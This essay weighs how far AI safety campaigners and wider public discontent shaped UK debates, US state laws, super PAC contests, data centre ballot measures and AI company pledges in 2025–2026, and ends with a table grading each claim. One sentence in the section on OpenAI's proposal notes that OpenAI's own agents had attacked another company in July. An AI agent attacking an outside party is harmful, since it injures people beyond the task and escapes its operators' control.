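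That comparison makes ControlAI look better than the critic intended. Protecting children is one of the safest political causes, so matching its support was a good result for a statement about extinction. But ControlAI's staff had spent a year briefing people individually, whereas MPs routinely sign motions like the one on protecting children.

The House of Lords also held two debates in January 2026, one that started from the risk of extinction and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour cites both as evidence that the group's plan works. The critic replied that the Lords have little power and debate five to ten subjects every working day. Still, both debates would have been hard to imagine in 2022, and ControlAI's briefings probably contributed to the change, along with the warnings of 2023 and the progress of AI. Neither debate obliged ministers to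 act, and Alfour accepted that the campaign had its statements "and still not the laws".

PauseAI's British branch, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, has a similar record on a smaller scale. It proposed a debate on AI safety that MPs held in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where they can question a minister but cannot pass a law. The branch sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. This is solid evidence that it has access to MPs, but it is less clear how many paid attention. Two months before the debate, the branch held a screening in Parliament of Michael Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill, and a reader of its annual review remembered the organisers saying that only one or two MPs came.

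### A letter to Google DeepMind

The branch's most interesting result came from an open letter to Demis Hassabis in August 2025, which more than 60 British politicians signed. Google DeepMind had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. The letter accused the company of breaking safety commitments it had made to governments. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release.

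In no other case did the response match the demand so closely. The politicians who signed the letter complained about a specific omission, and Google did not repeat it at the next opportunity. But TIME publicised the omission at the same time, which could have embarrassed the company even without the letter. The institute also had good reason to press for access itself, and Google may have planned to grant it anyway. The letter probably helped, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

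It was also a small concession, because the institute cannot stop a release and Google risked little more than some delay and an awkward finding. PauseAI wants companies to stop training such models, and Google made no concession on that.

### Laws in California and New York

Campaigners lost their first big legislative fight. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Encode, a youth organisation, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he feared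 the bill would stifle innovation and believed it was too broad.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise safety concerns. It dropped the earlier bill's provisions on liability and shutdown. Encode co-sponsored this bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it.

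New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that December. According to Fortune (2026), the law requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people. Leading the Future, the industry's main election network, opposed the original bill but accepted the version Hochul signed.

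Organisations worried about catastrophe helped draft and promote these bills, and the laws address the dangers those organisations care about. This is strong evidence of influence, but mostly the influence of professional lobbying. PauseAI's protests were drawing a few dozen people at the time, and no legislator seems to have cited them as a reason for a vote. Insiders also deserve some credit, because the laws largely require companies to publish and follow the kind of safety policy that Anthropic invented in 2023.

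In both states, the law passed after its sponsors reduced it to disclosure, something companies already did to some degree. Holly Elmore had argued that even a crude law could gain time. These laws mean some paperwork for companies but do not delay any models, although the required reports could give a future regulator something to enforce.

### The fight over federal bans on state laws

State AI laws remain in force only if Congress allows it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but 99 senators voted against the ban on 1 July.

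Those 99 votes overstate the opposition, since most senators joined the winning side only when the ban was already certain to fail. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had decided the outcome the day before by abandoning a compromise she had negotiated with the ban's main sponsor. Tennessee has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and groups that campaign for children's safety online had also objected to the ban.

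AI safety groups also lobbied hard against the ban. They had more at stake than most opponents, because it would have blocked the laws California and New York were about to adopt. But the ban also offended country musicians, parents and governors, and it might well have failed even if the safety groups had not lobbied. People worried about extinction were probably junior partners in the coalition that defeated it.

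It was also incomplete. An attempt to revive the ban in a defence bill failed later that year, but in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also pressured individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made the pressure and technology money campaign issues, and won his race for the state Senate in June.

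Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went much further in 2026, with a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress had passed safeguards. The bill had no realistic chance in a Republican Congress, but it is the federal proposal closest to what PauseAI US wants, because companies need new data centres to train much larger models and could not avoid a national halt by building in another county. Sanders talks about extinction, but most of the bill's natural supporters worry about jobs and household bills, so AI safety campaigners can claim at most part of the credit.

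### Money in the 2026 elections

The most expensive contest over AI policy was in the congressional elections. It ran mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026 the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to the network (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

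Public First, its main opponent, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Guardrails Alliance is another super PAC that supports regulation. None of these is a grass-roots group, and a win for Public First would mostly show the influence of Anthropic's money.

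The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him before the Democratic primary in June. Rogelberg puts the spending of all the pro-safety groups at $19 million. The combined total of about $27 million is roughly a third of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the election cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

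Lasher had already been the favourite, which weakens any claim by Leading the Future that it successfully punished his opponent. He was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, spent $10 million for him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, so the district would get a congressman who favours regulating AI whichever of the two won.

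Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning a seat. The attacks surely made Bores better known, but so did $19 million of spending in his support, which Calvin's explanation leaves out. A single race isn't enough to separate the two effects.

In November Democrats won control of Congress, and the AI industry did badly. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

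In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost, Stan reports. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their views on AI safety, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. A bad year for Republicans explains these results at least as well as a voter backlash against AI.

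The networks' success rates are no more helpful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, could claim to have won 92% of its races. It backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its November money into safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the next morning. Crypto supplied about two thirds of that money, so these defeats are weak evidence about AI.

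Many voters would not have known that AI was at stake. A Texas advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China (The Texas Tribune (2026)). AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Democratic research firm's survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen faster than any other issue. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that no candidate was clearly winning or losing because of AI alone, and the November results gave little reason to revise that conclusion.

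Campaigners gained something from the industry's poor showing. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future meant to frighten legislators elsewhere as much as to beat Bores. That threat is weaker after a year in which Fiefia won, Bores nearly won and Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But it may have deterred more legislators than these results suggest, because there is no record of the bills they decided not to write.

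### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a much more direct say on data centres. On 3 November, they opposed them in 40 of the 41 local measures that the election website Ballotpedia tracked (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). Fortune counted 45 measures, with voters opposing data centres in all but one (Political Wire, *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers*, 2026).

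The measures varied widely. Towns in California, Florida and Ohio passed five complete bans, and others in Kansas, Maine and Ohio passed twelve partial ones. Three places in Maine adopted moratoriums of only six months. Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition. Elsewhere, voters changed zoning rules or gave themselves a vote on any project above a certain size.

The exception was Harwood, a town of about 940 people in North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. This was not exactly a vote for data centres, because the measure would not have affected the one already being built there and the mayor argued that it would burden other businesses.

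Local concerns about utility bills and pollution are an obvious explanation for these results, and they are unrelated to superintelligence. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mahoney (2026) in an interview for *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of the measures.

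*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that voters in ten Ohio cities and villages approved charter restrictions on data centres, with help from a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio. Several of the measures won more than 70% of the vote. This is the best example so far of organised citizens changing AI-related rules. PauseAI might wish it could use the same method, in which residents voted on a building they could see and had the legal power to stop it.

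The votes may slow frontier AI a little by making sites scarcer and more expensive, but a company that cannot build in Pataskala, Ohio, can still build in most of the United States. Statewide action would matter more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in data centre construction, and the incoming governor of Texas had urged the previous governor to impose one. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that these candidates were also campaigning against high prices and an unpopular administration. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes an electorate that wanted to protect its jobs, homes and time and did not want transformation of any kind.

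### Demands on the companies

No leading AI company has stopped developing frontier models because protesters asked it to. Neither the open letter of March 2023 nor the hunger strikes of 2025 persuaded one to stop, and Hassabis did not make the conditional promise that Trazzi wanted.

Hassabis had backed a pause in principle before the London march of February 2026, so the march did not cause his support. The hunger strike is slightly more likely to have influenced him, since it came before he backed a pause and the strikers asked for something similar. But Hassabis had been worrying publicly about AI's risks for years, and his agreement in principle commits DeepMind to much less than a promise to stop if the other AI companies do.

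OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate, but objected that OpenAI's suggested measure of ability would be easy to game.

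This proposal looks closer to the campaigners' demands than anything the companies had offered before. It accepts that developers should hold back together, as Trazzi asked, and it concerns loss of control, which is not the issue that brought out voters in Pataskala. But development would continue up to each limit, so the proposal is not a pause, and the companies would set the limits themselves.

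OpenAI's decision also has other likely causes. Its own agents had attacked another company in July, and researchers inside the industry had been giving public warnings since September. A company that expects regulation may prefer to write the first draft of the rules itself. Protesters may have helped make the idea respectable, but no evidence connects their actions to the decision.

### Trump's change of tone

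Trump's remarks that autumn are even harder to trace to a campaign. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the White House Accord, and in October he announced a task force on AI. By early November, according to Reuters, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

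Campaigners had been busy in those weeks, but the president's party was also facing an election in which data centres were unpopular, and the break-in at Hugging Face had given his officials a security problem. Either would influence a president more than a few marches would. Some of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, had also been attacking AI companies, and Bannon had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence. The extinction-focused groups' message could have reached the president through these supporters, though nobody has shown that it did.

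The change was also smaller than it first appeared. On 19 November, after the election, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. That statement counts against treating the friendlier remarks of early November as a success for campaigning.

### What the campaigns cost

AI safety's success with the public has made it a target. The most expensive reaction was Leading the Future, but street campaigners did not provoke it. Kovacevich argues that it was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws, and he doubts that it would have existed otherwise. He speaks for technology companies, but the dates fit his account. The industry raised $100 million for it within months of the RAISE Act's passage, when PauseAI's protests still drew few people.

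Anthropic paid for much of the response to that money, which let opponents describe a dispute about public safety as a quarrel between two companies. A movement that takes $20 million from an AI developer also can't easily appear to speak for ordinary people. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, said that Anthropic and the "dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Lasher got applause on election night for telling both companies that he would not take his cues from either.

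Critics also dismiss anyone who warns of catastrophe as a "doomer", which lumps people who want incident reports together with people who expect everybody to die. Trump's "hoax" was a cruder version of the same dismissal. The damage from such labels is difficult to measure. Despite them, 112 British lawmakers signed a statement about extinction, and the governors of California and New York signed laws on catastrophic risk. The labels probably do the most harm in private, by discouraging officials who might have supported a modest rule but do not want colleagues to laugh at them.

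Partisan sorting could be the most lasting downside of campaigning on AI. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard lines on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Two of the country's best-known left-wingers introduced the moratorium bill in Congress. A Republican who agrees with them now has to take a position associated with the other party.

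The sorting by party is far from complete. Conserve Ohio is bipartisan, Fiefia and Blackburn are Republicans, and in Utah the Republican congressman Blake Moore beat a challenger from his own party who had attacked him for not opposing a huge data centre. Most of the sorting comes from the argument over data centres, not from warnings about extinction. It still affects the extinction-focused groups, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and any law they pass will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

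### Grading the claims

In the table, "well supported" means a group's actions led fairly directly to the result and other explanations are weaker. "Plausible" means the timing and content fit, but something else could have produced the result on its own. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence of a link, or the result never happened. The extinction-focused groups include professional lobbyists as well as protesters. Wider discontent covers people concerned mainly about jobs, bills, children's safety, data centres or the power of technology companies.

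| Claimed effect | Extinction-focused groups | Wider discontent |
|---|---|---|
| 112 British lawmakers backed a statement on extinction and binding rules | Well supported | Unsupported |
| MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, December 2025 | Well supported | Unsupported |
| The House of Lords debated extinction and a moratorium, January 2026 | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Google let Britain's institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release | Plausible | Unsupported |
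| California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk | Well supported for lobbying, unsupported for protest | Plausible |
| The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Plausible | Well supported |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to data centre construction | Plausible | Well supported |
| Industry-backed candidates lost in November 2026 | Unsupported | Plausible |
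| Towns voted to restrict data centres, November 2026 | Unsupported | Well supported |
| A leading AI company stopped frontier development | Unsupported: none has | Unsupported: none has |
| OpenAI proposed agreed limits on AI's abilities | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Trump spoke more favourably of guardrails | Unsupported | Plausible |
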